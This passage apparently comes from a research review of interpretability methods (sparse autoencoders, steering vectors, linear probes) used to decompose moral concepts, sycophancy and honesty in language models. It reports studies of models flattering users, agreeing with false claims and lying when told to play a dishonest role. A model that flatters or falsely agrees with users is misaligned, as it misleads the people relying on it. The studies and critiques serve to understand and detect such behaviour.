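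The dictionary usually has many more directions than the residual stream has dimensions, so there are endless ways to write the same activation as a sum. Training therefore favours sums with few terms. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, describe the usual objective, which in its simplest version is to minimise

$$\|h - \hat h\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i z_i$$

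The squared distance measures the copying error, and the penalty on the sum of strengths pushes most strengths to zero. Some newer SAEs instead keep only the strongest features, for example an average of 64 per token.

Researchers choose a sparse autoencoder's dictionary size, degree of sparsity and training text, but they don't name any concepts for it to learn. They work out what a feature means after training, usually by reading the passages that activate it most strongly.

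### The features nearest to each moral foundation

Yu and colleagues used SAEs to look for the components of five of the six moral foundations, leaving out liberty. For each foundation they assembled more than 200 one-sentence scenarios, such as a girl laughing at a student who forgets her lines in a school play. In 14 models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, they then computed the difference in means between these scenarios and 216 others about breaches of social convention.

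Breaches of convention make a better comparison set than neutral sentences because they are also mildly bad. The moral scenarios did not consistently score as more negative than the convention scenarios on a sentiment tool, since loyalty scenarios scored higher and authority scenarios scored lower. This is modest evidence that the five vectors don't simply share negative valence, although a tool that gives betrayals a positive score may not capture how bad the events are. All five vectors subtract the same convention set, so one SAE feature could still rank highly for several foundations.

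Published SAEs existed for only four of the 14 models. Three of these models had SAEs with about 131,000 features per layer, and the fourth had about 33,000. At every fourth layer, Yu and colleagues picked the ten features whose directions had the highest cosine similarity with each foundation's vector. In the two Llama models, these similarities peaked in the middle layers, well above a random baseline. In the two Qwen models, they were highest near the first or last layers.

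For each feature, GPT-5.1 read the passages from 50,000 web documents that activated it most strongly and suggested a label. Five people who knew the theory checked the moral labels and corrected about 8% of them.

The main finding is that broad moral foundations consist of "interpretable, atomic features". The leading example is care in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which supposedly splits into physical suffering and emotional distress. The evidence for physical suffering is reasonable, since that feature fires on a graphic account of maggots eating rabbits alive. But the paper's table labels the "emotional distress" feature "Organizational management systems, methods, and processes" and assigns it to the authority foundation, and the sample passage is about maintenance procedures. The feature number may be wrong, but no other feature in the table has a label about emotional distress. The closest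 is one for traumatic tragedies and collective suffering.

The split would also be less surprising because the researchers put both kinds of suffering into the vector, which could make features for both rank highly. They included emotional harm as a separate subtype of the care scenarios and asked a language model for 120 examples of it in a separate prompt.

Some of the other labels are only loosely moral. In Qwen2.5-7B, one care feature fires on descriptions of healthy low-calorie food, and in the Llama model, one authority feature fires on job titles containing "assistant". None of the four models had a feature that could be confidently labeled as loyalty, so Yu and colleagues have no named components for one of the five foundations. They attribute this to the small number of documents, which is plausible.

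### Steering with ten features or with the whole vector

Yu and colleagues also tested whether the ten features could do the work of the whole vector. They scaled each feature's direction to length 1, added up the ten, and scaled the total to length 1 again:

$$v_{\text{features}} \propto \sum_{i=1}^{10} \frac{d_i}{\|d_i\|}$$

They steered with this sum and, separately, with the foundation's own vector, at strengths of up to 20% of the typical activation length. They then measured the model's score for that foundation on a moral questionnaire. Across four models and five foundations, the summed features had the larger effect in 17 of 20 comparisons. A straight line fitted to the 20 pairs of effects had a slope of 2.57, so the features' advantage tended to be greater where the foundation's own vector was more effective.

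Some agreement between a foundation's vector and the sum of its ten features was automatic, because the features were the ten closest to the vector. The agreement therefore doesn't by itself show that the foundation is the sum of those features. In a dictionary of 131,072 random directions in 4,096 dimensions, the ten closest to any given vector each have a cosine of about 0.06 with it, and their sum has a cosine of about 0.20. If the real features each had a cosine of 0.2 with the foundation's vector and were otherwise unrelated, their sum would have a cosine of 0.54 with it. Steering with that sum would push the model toward the foundation regardless of what each feature meant.

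The larger effect weakens the case for the claim. If the sum worked only through its component along the whole vector, it should have had a smaller effect than a push of the same length along the vector itself. Something else in the ten features probably also affects the questionnaire answers. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the features also lowered accuracy on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, by about 3.4 percentage points at the strongest setting, compared with at most 0.6 for the whole vector.

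Another possible explanation is the difference in layers. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, Yu and colleagues steered with the whole vector at layer 3 and with the features at layer 16. They chose the layers by the effect of a fixed-size push, but compared the results relative to activation length, which grows in later layers. The 17 wins may therefore partly reflect the choice of layers. Repeating the comparison at a single layer would be easy.

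A direction that made the model agree more with any statement could raise its score for every foundation on the moral questionnaire. Yu and colleagues corrected for this response style in a second questionnaire, about general values, but they don't describe doing so for the moral one. Steering with ten features from a different foundation would be a good control, because it would show whether the care features raise the care score in particular.

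The loyalty results suggest that a strong steering effect doesn't require interpretable components. In the Llama model, the whole vectors for loyalty and authority hardly moved the scores, while the summed features moved both. Yu and colleagues suggest that safety training partly "submerged" these foundations into the model's representation of social convention, and that the features recover them. But none of the features in the sum was confidently labeled as loyalty.

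Even equal steering effects would not establish equal content, since Venkatesh and Kurapath showed that quite different vectors can steer alike. *Readout Scaling Shapes Sparse Feature Recovery* (2026) makes the related point that, in networks that choose actions, a combination of SAE directions can be a useful intervention even if no single feature represents a meaningful concept. How researchers select features also matters. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (2026) selected features by a regression coefficient instead of a cosine and steered gently with each one. The steering effect had the opposite sign to the coefficient in 21 to 50% of cases, depending on the test.

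In a stricter test, Liga and colleagues set a group of moral features to zero while leaving the SAE's reconstruction error in place, and compared the effect with that of removing random groups of features. This comparison is still imperfect, because the moral group can contain the most active features in the dictionary, and then no random group is equally active. They therefore report the size of the vector that each removal subtracted from the activations.

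### Feature splitting

The list of components also depends on the size of the dictionary. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a "math" feature that splits into "algebra", "geometry" and so on when researchers train a larger SAE on the same activations. This is called feature splitting, and it happens because a larger dictionary has room for specialised directions, and one specialised feature can often replace a general feature plus a correction.

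Splitting can remove the broad concept from the dictionary. Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025) explain in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* that a "punctuation mark" feature may be replaced by separate features for commas, full stops and question marks. The general punctuation direction is then present only as part of each narrower direction. If "care" split in a similar way, an SAE would have features for famine, bullying and animal cruelty but none for care, even if the model itself used a single care direction.

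The authority features in Qwen3-30B look like a case of this. At layer 39, Yu and colleagues list three features for the founding or introduction, founding or creation, and founding or establishment of institutions, and two more for institutional programmes. These five make up half of the ten authority features at that layer. Because the steering sum weights each feature equally, a theme that the dictionary splits into five features counts five times.

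Leask and colleagues studied the effect of dictionary size directly, using eight SAEs of 768 to 98,304 features for the small model GPT-2. They inserted individual features from a larger SAE into a smaller one and checked whether the smaller one reconstructed activations better. Some features improved reconstruction by adding information the smaller SAE lacked. Others made it worse because they duplicated information it already had, and these worked only as replacements for existing features.

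A larger dictionary is therefore more complete, but its features are not necessarily more basic. To test this, Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE, called a meta-SAE, on the 49,152 feature directions of one of the larger dictionaries. The meta-SAE was trained to reconstruct each direction from about four of 2,304 more general ones. "Einstein", a single feature in the larger dictionary, became a sum of directions for scientists, famous people, Germany, astronomy, electricity and words starting with E. Many of the general directions resembled features in a smaller SAE trained on ordinary activations.

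The sums only approximate the feature directions, explaining 55% of their variance, and some include odd terms, such as Californian cities in the sum for the Android operating system. When a language model had to match a sum's description to one of five features, it was right 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. Leask and colleagues conclude that no dictionary size gives a unique, complete and indivisible set of features, and recommend choosing the size to suit the task. They studied only two fairly small models, but their argument doesn't depend on model size.

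The same method could test whether evaluative concepts are sums of simpler traits. If a large dictionary had a feature for "harmless", researchers could use a meta-SAE to try to rebuild its direction from more general ones, without specifying honesty or care in advance. If the resulting sum included both honesty and care, it would be better evidence than ten features chosen for their closeness to a vector.

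### Feature absorption

Splitting leaves features with clear meanings. Absorption is harder to notice because the broad feature remains but stops firing on some cases it should cover.

Suppose a model represents harm along (1, 0), and bullying adds (0, 1). Bullying is always harmful, so a text about bullying has the activation (1, 1). An SAE could learn those two directions, and both features would fire with strength 1, for a total of 2. Or it could learn (1, 0) for harm and (0.71, 0.71) for bullying, so that the bullying direction already includes harm. Then only the bullying feature needs to fire, with strength 1.41. Both dictionaries reconstruct the activation exactly, but the penalty on total strength favours the second, in which the harm feature does not fire on the bullying text.

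Chanin and colleagues produced feature absorption in an artificial setting with four known directions. The SAE recovered all four when they occurred independently. When one direction occurred only together with another, the feature for the narrower direction also included the broader one, and the feature for the broader direction did not activate when the narrower one was present. Chanin and colleagues also prove that absorption lowers the training loss in this situation.

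Chanin and colleagues give a real example from Gemma-2-2B, where one SAE feature seems to detect words that begin with S. It fires on most such words but not on "short", which has its own feature. The direction of the "short" feature has a cosine of 0.12 with a probe for "starts with S", about a fifth of the main feature's. But the "short" feature fires about five times as strongly, so it contributes a similar amount of "starts with S" to the activation. Removing the "short" feature sharply reduced the model's ability to name the word's first letter, but removing only the part that did not lie along the probe had little effect.

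"A is for Absorption" reports absorption in every SAE tested, including hundreds of published ones, with higher rates in larger and sparser SAEs. All the measurements used features for a word's first letter, so the rate for moral concepts could be quite different. But absorption arises when one concept implies another, as bullying implies harm. A developer who monitored only a "harm" feature might therefore miss harms, such as bullying, that are common enough to have their own features.

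A related problem could affect honesty and care, neither of which implies the other. Leask and colleagues illustrate it with coloured shapes. A small dictionary might have three features for colours and three for shapes, so a blue square activates two features. A larger dictionary can have nine features, one for each combination, so the same square activates only one. Because honest texts are often caring too, a large dictionary might merge honesty and care into a single feature even if the model keeps them separate.

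Absorption also changes the angle between features. In the bullying example, the harm and bullying features have a cosine similarity of 0 in one dictionary and 0.71 in the other, although the model's activations are identical. Overlap between narrow SAE features and a broad one is therefore weak evidence of how the model builds its concepts.

### Matryoshka SAEs

Bussmann and colleagues argue that these problems come from the training objective and have a fairly simple remedy. Their Matryoshka SAE, named after Russian nesting dolls, contains several dictionaries nested inside one another. The version for Gemma-2-2B has 65,536 features, and the first 2,048 must copy the activations as well as they can alone. The first 6,144 must do the same, and so on up to the full set. If $\hat h_m$ is the copy that uses only the first $m$ features, the objective adds up the errors over all the sizes:

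$$\sum_{m} \|h - \hat h_m\|^2$$

Later features can't make up for gaps in an early one. If the "harm" feature did not activate on texts about bullying, the smallest dictionary would reconstruct the model's activations on those texts poorly, and training would penalize that error.

In a small model trained on children's stories, a standard SAE with 300 features had one for female words, including "she", "girl" and "Lily". With 1,000 features, it stopped firing on "Lily", which had acquired its own feature. A Matryoshka SAE with 25,000 features kept the general one intact and had a separate "Lily" feature as well. On Gemma-2-2B, Bussmann and colleagues compared the two designs with about 40 features active per token:

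| | Standard SAE | Matryoshka SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Absorption rate | 0.49 | 0.05 |
| Features needed per first letter | 3 | 1 |
| Variance explained | 72% | 70% |

Training took about 50% longer, which seems a small drawback if the aim is to keep broad concepts intact. *C²R* (2026), which proposes a competing method, criticizes the poorer reconstruction and the lack of a clear theory of why nesting should work.

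Other critics doubt that the resulting hierarchy is reliable. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?* (2026) found that Matryoshka SAEs remain prone to a "soft" form of absorption, which changes how strongly a general feature fires instead of switching it off. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) notes that nesting does not guarantee that different training runs will produce the same features. According to *Tree SAE* (2026), Matryoshka SAEs learn broad and narrow features without identifying which narrow feature belongs to which broad one.

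Nesting also biases the test of whether broad concepts are sums of simpler directions. Training favours an SAE that learns a broad direction early and leaves only corrections to the later features, so the result will tend to look like a shared axis plus remainders. A standard SAE of the same size may represent the same activations with narrow directions that each contain the broad one. The researcher also sets the sizes of the nested dictionaries, and so influences which concepts count as broad.

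### Why an SAE can misread a steering vector

A researcher could also put the "harmless" direction itself through an SAE's encoder and read off its components, instead of choosing features by cosine similarity. Early attempts at this had mixed results. Some of the features seemed irrelevant, and vectors rebuilt from the features often steered much worse than the originals. *Can sparse autoencoders be used to decompose and interpret steering vectors?* (Mayne, Yang and Mahdi, 2024) explains why, using a vector for corrigibility, or willingness to accept correction, in Gemma 2 2B.

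An SAE learns to copy activations, and a steering vector is a difference between activations. It is much shorter than an activation, so the encoder's built-in constants $b$ can swamp it. Mayne and colleagues demonstrated this by giving the SAE a vector of zeros, which has no components at all. These are the strengths of four features that appeared among the top five for both vectors:

| Feature | Corrigibility vector | Zero vector |
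|---|---|---|
| 4888 | 95.04 | 89.06 |
| 15603 | 36.34 | 35.94 |
| 7589 | 18.89 | 19.80 |
| 2350 | 11.35 | 10.74 |

Most of the apparent content of "corrigibility" came from the encoder's constants. Making the steering vector longer doesn't solve this problem. Ordinary activations contain a default part that hardly depends on the text, and the constants cancel it. For feature 4888, the default part is strongly negative and the constant is 86.2. Subtracting one activation from another to make a steering vector removes the default part, so the constant has nothing to cancel.

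A separate problem is that the SAE cannot assign negative strengths. Among the features that fired on the corrigibility prompts, 51.2% fired more strongly on the negative examples than on the positive ones. A faithful decomposition would subtract these features, but the SAE gives them a strength of zero.

When a steering vector points away from a feature, the SAE may activate an unrelated feature instead. Suppose one feature lies along (1, 0) and another along (−0.82, 0.57), so that their cosine is −0.82. The steering vector (−1, 0) means "less of the first feature". Its inner product with the first feature is −1, which the encoder turns into zero. Its inner product with the second is 0.82, so the SAE may activate that feature. Mayne and colleagues found a real pair of features with this cosine, in which the second feature rarely fired on either kind of prompt.

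This matters particularly for harmlessness, which is largely the absence of harmful traits. A vector from harmful to harmless texts may consist mostly of less violence, fraud and cruelty, and an SAE that can't subtract features would have to represent it using other features. Yu and colleagues' method avoids the encoder's constants because it only compares directions. But it keeps only the features with the ten highest positive cosines, so it omits any feature that a foundation's vector subtracts, such as one for etiquette.

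Mayne and colleagues suggested instead putting the positive and negative texts through the SAE separately and then subtracting the feature strengths. The SAE then processes only ordinary activations, and the differences can be negative. A drawback is that every comparison includes the SAE's reconstruction error twice.

A more recent remedy is to train a new SAE on the differences themselves. In *Disentangling Steering Vectors*, Hiramatsu, Atarashi and colleagues (2026) matched the activation at each token of an unsafe response with the most similar activation from safe responses, and took the difference. They trained a small SAE on these differences, with no constant term in its decoder, so each reconstructed difference is strictly a sum of learned directions. The strength of each direction still can't be negative, but the SAE can learn "less fraud" as a separate direction. To name each direction,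 they had a judge model compare responses steered with it to unsteered ones.

Hiramatsu and colleagues found that the overall "unsafe" vector contained components related to rejecting requests. Removing these components from the vector changed the model's behaviour in a targeted way. The unsafe-versus-safe contrast had therefore mixed a signal about harm with one about refusal, as the work on harmful requests suggested it would. The number of components still depends partly on the researchers' choices, because they kept the dictionary small, assuming there would be few components, and used judge models to discard directions whose meanings overlapped.

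## Sycophancy and its proposed components

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to flatter users, or to agree with them when it shouldn't. It is narrower than "harmless" but broad enough that researchers have proposed two sets of simpler components for it. One set consists of separate behaviours, such as false agreement and praise. The other consists of personality traits, some added and others subtracted.

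In *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?*, Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) reviewed 70 papers and surveyed 106 experts. About 94% of the experts agreed that sycophancy is a significant problem, but they disagreed about which behaviours count as sycophantic. Benchmarks can also produce conflicting rankings. Gemini ranked as the most sycophantic model tested on a benchmark that measures whether models give in to factual rebuttals, but as the least sycophantic on one that measures social validation.

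### False agreement, genuine agreement and praise

Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, built short exchanges in which a user states a belief, for example that 18 − 12 = 5, and the model replies. They varied whether the user was right, whether the reply agreed, and whether it praised the user. One of their nine datasets covered arithmetic and the others simple factual claims. They kept only questions that the model reliably answered correctly when asked neutrally, so that ignorance could not explain why it agreed with a false claim.

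| | User is right | User is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Reply agrees | Genuine agreement | Sycophantic agreement |
| Reply disagrees | Incorrect disagreement | Correct disagreement |

The directions for sycophantic agreement, genuine agreement and praise were each the difference in mean activations between replies with the behaviour and all other replies. In Qwen3-30B, the two agreement directions had a cosine of about 0.99 in layers 2 to 10, but only about 0.07 by layer 25. The cosine rose somewhat again from layer 30. The praise direction had a cosine below 0.2 with both agreement directions at every layer. Four other models, with 4 to 70 billion parameters, showed the same pattern.

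The early layers apparently represent whether the reply agrees, and later ones also represent whether it is right to agree. We can make this more precise by writing the two agreement directions as

$$r_{\text{genuine}} = a + b, \qquad r_{\text{sycophantic}} = a - b$$

The two kinds of agreement are equally common in the dataset, so $a$ points exactly from disagreeing replies to agreeing ones. The vector $b$ points from wrong agreement to right agreement. If $a$ and $b$ are perpendicular, then

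$$\cos(r_{\text{genuine}}, r_{\text{sycophantic}}) = \frac{\|a\|^2 - \|b\|^2}{\|a\|^2 + \|b\|^2}$$

A cosine of 0.99 means that $b$ is about 7% as long as $a$, and a cosine of 0.07 means that it is about 93% as long. The two directions could therefore separate simply because the model's signal for correctness grows until it is nearly as strong as its signal for agreement. Sycophantic agreement would then be a sum of agreement and falsehood.

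Any two vectors can be written as $a + b$ and $a - b$, so the algebra alone is not evidence that $a$ and $b$ are meaningful components. The useful test would be whether $b$ matches a truth direction derived from unrelated texts. Vennemeyer and colleagues leave open how sycophantic agreement relates to honesty.

The praise direction distinguishes replies with praise from replies without it, but not excessive praise from deserved praise, because Vennemeyer and colleagues counted all praise in their data as sycophantic. They justified this by introducing the user as a professor, since it is excessive to call a professor brilliant for subtracting 12 from 18.

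### Steering one behaviour at a time

If a single direction $s$ controlled all sycophantic behaviour, adding a vector $v$ to the activations could affect each behaviour only through the inner product $v \cdot s$. Any vector that increased false agreement would then also increase praise. A vector that changes one and not the other is therefore evidence against a single sycophancy direction, but only if the unchanged behaviour had room to change.

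Vennemeyer and colleagues steered three models with each direction. The table shows the average change in the target behaviour across layers, in percentage points, followed by the largest change in either of the other two behaviours.

| Model | Sycophantic agreement | Genuine agreement | Praise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B | 16.6 / 1.0 | 8.7 / 0.4 | 9.3 / 0.4 |
| Qwen3-4B | 10.4 / 1.5 | 4.1 / 0.2 | 3.9 / 0.0 |
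| Llama-3.1-8B | 7.1 / 0.6 | 7.6 / 2.2 | 38.8 / 7.9 |

This is good evidence that praise and false agreement don't depend on the same direction. Before steering, the models almost never agreed with false claims, so the praise direction could have increased false agreement a lot, but it mostly didn't. But the measure of praise was narrow, because a classifier judged only the adjective that the model used to complete "you are".

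The results are weaker evidence that the two kinds of agreement are separate. Vennemeyer and colleagues steered the models toward sycophantic agreement and away from genuine agreement, but a single "agree with the user" direction could have produced both results. Before steering, the models already agreed with nearly all the true claims and almost none of the false ones. Steering toward that single direction would therefore mainly increase agreement with false claims, and steering away from it would mainly reduce agreement with true ones.

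A harder test on Qwen3-30B, using questions about common misconceptions, largely avoids this problem. The unsteered model agreed with the user's misinformation in 49.8% of its answers and with true claims in 6.2%. Steering toward sycophantic agreement raised false agreement by 2.9 percentage points and genuine agreement by 0.1. Steering toward genuine agreement raised genuine agreement by 2.9 points and false agreement by 0.9. These effects are small, but a single agreement direction would not easily explain them.

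Vennemeyer and colleagues also removed the subspace containing all of a behaviour's directions and tried to detect each behaviour in what was left. Detection of the removed behaviour fell to chance, which was inevitable because any direction inside a removed subspace gives a reading of zero. More informatively, the other behaviours usually remained detectable, except in roughly the first ten layers, where removing either kind of agreement made the other harder to detect. Steering also remained selective when they removed the subspaces of the two behaviours they weren't targeting.

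Other researchers have steered "sycophancy" with one vector, which could work even if false agreement and flattery are separate behaviours. Their sycophantic examples may have contained both, and a vector computed as a difference in means would then push the model toward both.

### Sycophancy as a signed sum of personality traits

Jain, Yost and Abdullah (2025), in *Sycophancy as compositions of Atomic Psychometric Traits*, start from HEXACO, a model of human personality with six broad traits: honesty-humility, emotionality, extraversion, agreeableness, conscientiousness and openness to experience. Each trait has four narrower facets. They propose five formulas for sycophancy, each of which adds two facets and subtracts a third. One of them is

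$$r_{\text{sycophancy}} \approx r_{\text{flexibility}} + r_{\text{sentimentality}} - r_{\text{inquisitiveness}}$$

Flexibility, a facet of agreeableness, makes people willing to accommodate others. Sentimentality, a facet of emotionality, makes them sensitive to what others feel. Inquisitiveness, a facet of openness, would make them question what they hear, so the formula subtracts it. Jain and colleagues predict that adding this sum to a model's activations will make it agree more often, especially with emotionally charged statements, and make fewer counter-suggestions. Removing the sum should make polite disagreement more likely.

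The paper doesn't test this prediction. It uses 200 contrasting pairs for each of the six broad traits and for sycophancy, and reports cosines between the resulting directions in four Llama and Qwen models with 0.5 to 3 billion parameters. Sycophancy was closest to extraversion and had little or no relation to openness, conscientiousness or emotionality. None of the five sums could be computed because the paper has no directions for the facets, and it leaves steering with the sums to future work.

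The cosines offer little support for the formulas. In three of the five formulas, two of the three facets belong to traits that had little or no relation to sycophancy. Sycophancy was also related to honesty-humility, and Jain and colleagues suggest that modesty might amplify sycophancy, but one of their formulas subtracts modesty.

A facet can be part of the sum even if its cosine with sycophancy is low. Suppose flexibility and inquisitiveness have a cosine of 0.6, and sycophancy is exactly flexibility minus 0.6 times inquisitiveness. The cosine between sycophancy and inquisitiveness is then 0. Testing the proposal requires regressing the sycophancy direction on all the facet directions together, then steering with the fitted sum.

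A vector that has a low cosine with a sycophancy vector can still affect sycophantic behaviour. In *Playing Devil's Advocate*, Kelkar, Kakaria and colleagues (2026) steered two models with vectors for the roles of skeptic, judge and devil's advocate, built from role-playing data. These vectors had cosines below 0.17 in magnitude with a vector built specifically for sycophancy, but they still reduced the models' preference for agreeing with users' philosophical opinions. The reduction was 68% as large as the sycophancy vector's in Gemma 2 27B and 98% as large in Qwen 3 32B. Random vectors also reduced this preference in Qwen, so part of the effect there may come from any large change to the model's activations.

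The same experiment is a rough test of whether accommodating traits produce sycophancy. In Gemma, steering toward the roles of peacekeeper, pacifist and collaborator had almost no effect on sycophancy on average. This fits poorly with formulas that all include a facet of agreeableness, although a role is not the same as a trait. Kelkar and colleagues also cite contrary evidence from a study of role-playing models, in which a persona's agreeableness correlated with its sycophancy at up to 0.87.

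### The later version

Jain and colleagues returned to the idea in *Gotta Catch them all* (Jain, Yost and Abdullah, 2026). They now describe three modes of sycophancy, each with its own list of facets. Passive affiliation is agreement meant to preserve warmth, strategic ingratiation is meant to win approval, and defensive conflict avoidance is meant to escape a confrontation. The formula for strategic ingratiation, for example, is flexibility plus liveliness minus sincerity.

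The researchers wrote a persona prompt for each mode and compared Gemma-2-9B's activations with those under a neutral persona, across 948 situations. Injecting the main directions for strategic ingratiation into a neutral run reproduced 98% of that persona's measured effect. But these directions came from the persona prompt itself, and the researchers still didn't add trait vectors together, so the result doesn't show that the vectors for liveliness and the other facets would add up to the same directions. The later paper again leaves steering between modes to future work.

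The modes produced very similar responses. A judge model that had to match each response to one of five personas (the three modes, neutral and anti-sycophantic) was right only 57.8% of the time. A linear probe on the model's activations told the modes apart perfectly from layer 14, but every example of a mode began with the same persona prompt, so the probe could have succeeded by recognising the prompt.

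Jain and colleagues therefore repeated the test without persona prompts, and the probe was still 96.7% accurate at layer 18. But each mode now had its own type of situation: an upset person who wanted reassurance, an opportunity for status, or a hostile opponent. Jain and colleagues acknowledge that patterns in the situation text could explain the separation between modes. The mode directions from these situations also had cosines of only 0.08 to 0.12 with those from the persona prompts.

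The three persona directions had cosines of 0.63 to 0.87 with one another, which suggests a large shared component. Some of it must come from the method, since each direction was computed by subtracting the same neutral persona, and all three prompts tell the model to adjust or shift its position. We can't tell from these results whether the model has three separate reasons for agreeing or a single tendency that appears differently in different situations.

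### One disposition or several?

Praise seems to have its own pattern. Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Praise*, count praise as sycophantic only when it exceeds what the user's contribution deserves, given the user's expected ability. By this measure, GPT-5.4 praised users excessively in 53.9% of its responses to moral reasoning, compared with 15.1% of its responses overall. From the least deserving tenth of cases to the most deserving tenth, deserved praise rose about 200-fold on their scale, but the praise GPT-5.4 gave rose only about fourfold.

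Models may agree with users' false claims largely because they change their answers too readily in response to new information, a habit that is useful in moderation. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad draw this conclusion about factual sycophancy in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026). The models they tested followed false claims from experts and reference works even more often than false claims from users. Telling a model that the user would never see its answer made little difference.

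Researchers identified 1,000 weights that supported false agreement in each of two small language models and set them to zero. The models gave in to users less often, but they also became less willing to accept correct information from reliable sources. When the researchers searched separately for weights that supported learning from reliable sources, about a third were the same, compared with 70 to 85% when they repeated the original search with different examples. They found no consistent evidence that the mechanism also produces excessive praise for users' work or excessive validation of their views.

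This is compatible with the finding that steering can change false agreement without affecting genuine agreement. In the controlled datasets, genuine agreement meant confirming an answer the model already knew, so the model never had to learn anything from the user. A steering vector could therefore pass that test and still make the model worse at accepting corrections.

*The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) provides some evidence for a common disposition. It measures three facets of perceived sycophancy: uncritical agreement, obsequiousness and excitement. Models prompted to be highly sycophantic scored higher on all three. But a model that has learned the meaning of the word "sycophantic" could produce all three behaviours without a single mechanism for them. Training on human approval could also have encouraged both agreement and flattery through separate mechanisms. The steering results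 favour separate mechanisms for these two behaviours.

### Kinds and ingredients

The two proposals use "component" in different senses. It can mean a kind, with each instance of the concept belonging to one kind or another, or an ingredient that is combined with others in every instance. As with categories of harm, the average direction alone isn't enough to tell which sense applies.

Suppose the direction for false agreement is (1, 0) and the direction for praise is (0, 1). If half of all sycophantic replies contain only false agreement and the other half contain only praise, their average activation is (0.5, 0.5). The average is the same if every reply contains some of each and has an activation of (0.5, 0.5). A regression of the average on the two narrow directions fits perfectly in both cases, but each reply's cosine similarity with the average is 0.71 in the first case and 1 in the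 second.

A concept can have several kinds, each with its own components. For example, false agreement and praise are kinds of sycophancy, and agreement and falsehood may be components of false agreement. The five HEXACO formulas amount to five kinds of sycophancy with three components each, so the HEXACO proposal is compatible with finding several separate behaviours.

The difference between a kind of sycophancy and an ingredient of it matters to a developer deciding what to remove. A model without the direction for false agreement could still flatter users, which is another kind of sycophancy. Removing an ingredient could weaken every reply that depends on it, including good ones. A model with no tendency to agree would no longer accept a user's claim that 18 − 12 = 5, but it might also fail to confirm that the answer is 6.

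## Whether honesty is itself a single direction

Honesty may not be a simple component of "harmless", because "honest" could be as mixed a concept as "sycophantic". A car dealer who says a gearbox is sound may be wrong without lying, because he believes it. He may also lie and turn out to be right. Or he may say only that the car passed its last inspection, which is true, and hope the buyer doesn't ask about the gearbox.

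A direction for "honest" could track whether a statement is true, whether the speaker believes it, whether the speaker intends to mislead, or whether the speaker manipulates the listener without saying anything false. Each experiment tests only some of these possibilities, and few datasets separate them cleanly.

### True and false statements

In early work on truth, Marks and Tegmark (2023) found that a linear probe could separate a model's activations on simple true statements from those on false ones. A model presumably believes most simple facts, so such a probe can't distinguish what is true from what the model believes.

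Negation caused trouble for these probes. As Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025) recount in *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, Levinstein and Herrmann found that accuracy dropped by roughly 20% when the statements contained a "not". In 2024 Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler explained the failure with two directions instead of one. Let $\tau$ be 1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and let $p$ be 1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. Then, for statements on one topic with average activation $\mu$,

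$$f(x) \approx \mu + \tau\, t_G + \tau p\, t_P$$

The vector $t_G$ is a general truth direction, and $t_P$ is a truth direction that reverses for negated statements. A probe trained only on affirmative statements learns roughly $t_G + t_P$, while the direction from false to true among negated statements is $t_G - t_P$. The inner product of these two directions is $\|t_G\|^2 - \|t_P\|^2$. If $t_P$ is the longer vector, this is negative, and the probe will classify true negated statements as false and false ones as true.

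This reversal does happen in early layers. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026), probes trained on simple affirmative facts were nearly perfect on such facts from layer 4 onward. But in layers 4 to 10, their AUROC on the negated versions was close to 0, so they almost always scored false statements above true ones. Probes in the middle layers generalised well. Perhaps the early layers encode only that "Paris" goes with "France", and later layers also encode the effect of the "not".

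So even the direction for "true" found from affirmative statements is a sum of two directions. Averaging it with the direction found from negated statements recovers $t_G$, but a researcher has to know in advance that negation matters.

### Correct and incorrect answers

Azizian and colleagues studied a slightly different question, whether a model's own answer is correct. They trained a probe on each of seven datasets covering general knowledge, reading comprehension, biology and mathematics. In Qwen2.5-7B, most pairs of probes had cosines below 0.5. The probes for two general-knowledge datasets had a cosine above 0.7, and each worked well on the other's dataset.

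They also ran a version of the regression test, looking for the weighted sum of the other six probes that best separated correct from incorrect answers in each dataset. This sum did worse than the dataset's own probe. The result is evidence against a strong shared axis, because adding up six probes should have brought out whatever they had in common. It is otherwise unsurprising, since one wouldn't expect correctness in biology to consist of correctness in arithmetic and trivia.

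"Orthogonal" is too strong a word for these results, though. Two random directions in a 3,584-dimensional space typically have a cosine of about 0.017 in magnitude, so a cosine of 0.3 is well above chance. *Do Hidden States Know More Than the Model Says?* (2026) found less overlap among correctness directions for three tasks in five models, with no cosine above 0.31 and most below 0.17. By contrast, *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) reports that truthfulness probes generalise well, and that more capable models represent truth more consistently under negation.

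None of this evidence directly measures honesty. A model that gets a biology question wrong has usually made a mistake rather than lied, and a correctness probe may be detecting how confident the model is.

### A general direction or a sum of specific ones?

In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) tried to reconcile the conflicting results. They compared definitional, empirical, logical, fictional and ethical truth in Llama-3.3-70B. A probe trained on any one of these types worked well on the others.

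Two kinds of lying were exceptions, and the truth probes scored an AUROC of about 0.55 on both. In the first, the model abandoned its own answer to agree with a user who claimed expertise, so this dataset tested belief. In the second, the prompt told the model to play a dishonest person, and Ying and colleagues labeled true statements as lies because they broke the user's expectation. A probe that tracked literal truth should have scored near 0 on these reversed labels, so the instruction to be dishonest seems to have disrupted the signal itself.

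A probe trained on all the datasets together did well on all of them. Ying and colleagues conclude that a general truth direction exists and that narrower training fails to find it, but they also suggest that the general directions may be superpositions of specific ones. A probe that adds up perpendicular directions for factual falsehoods and sycophantic lies would detect both, so success on every dataset doesn't require a shared axis.

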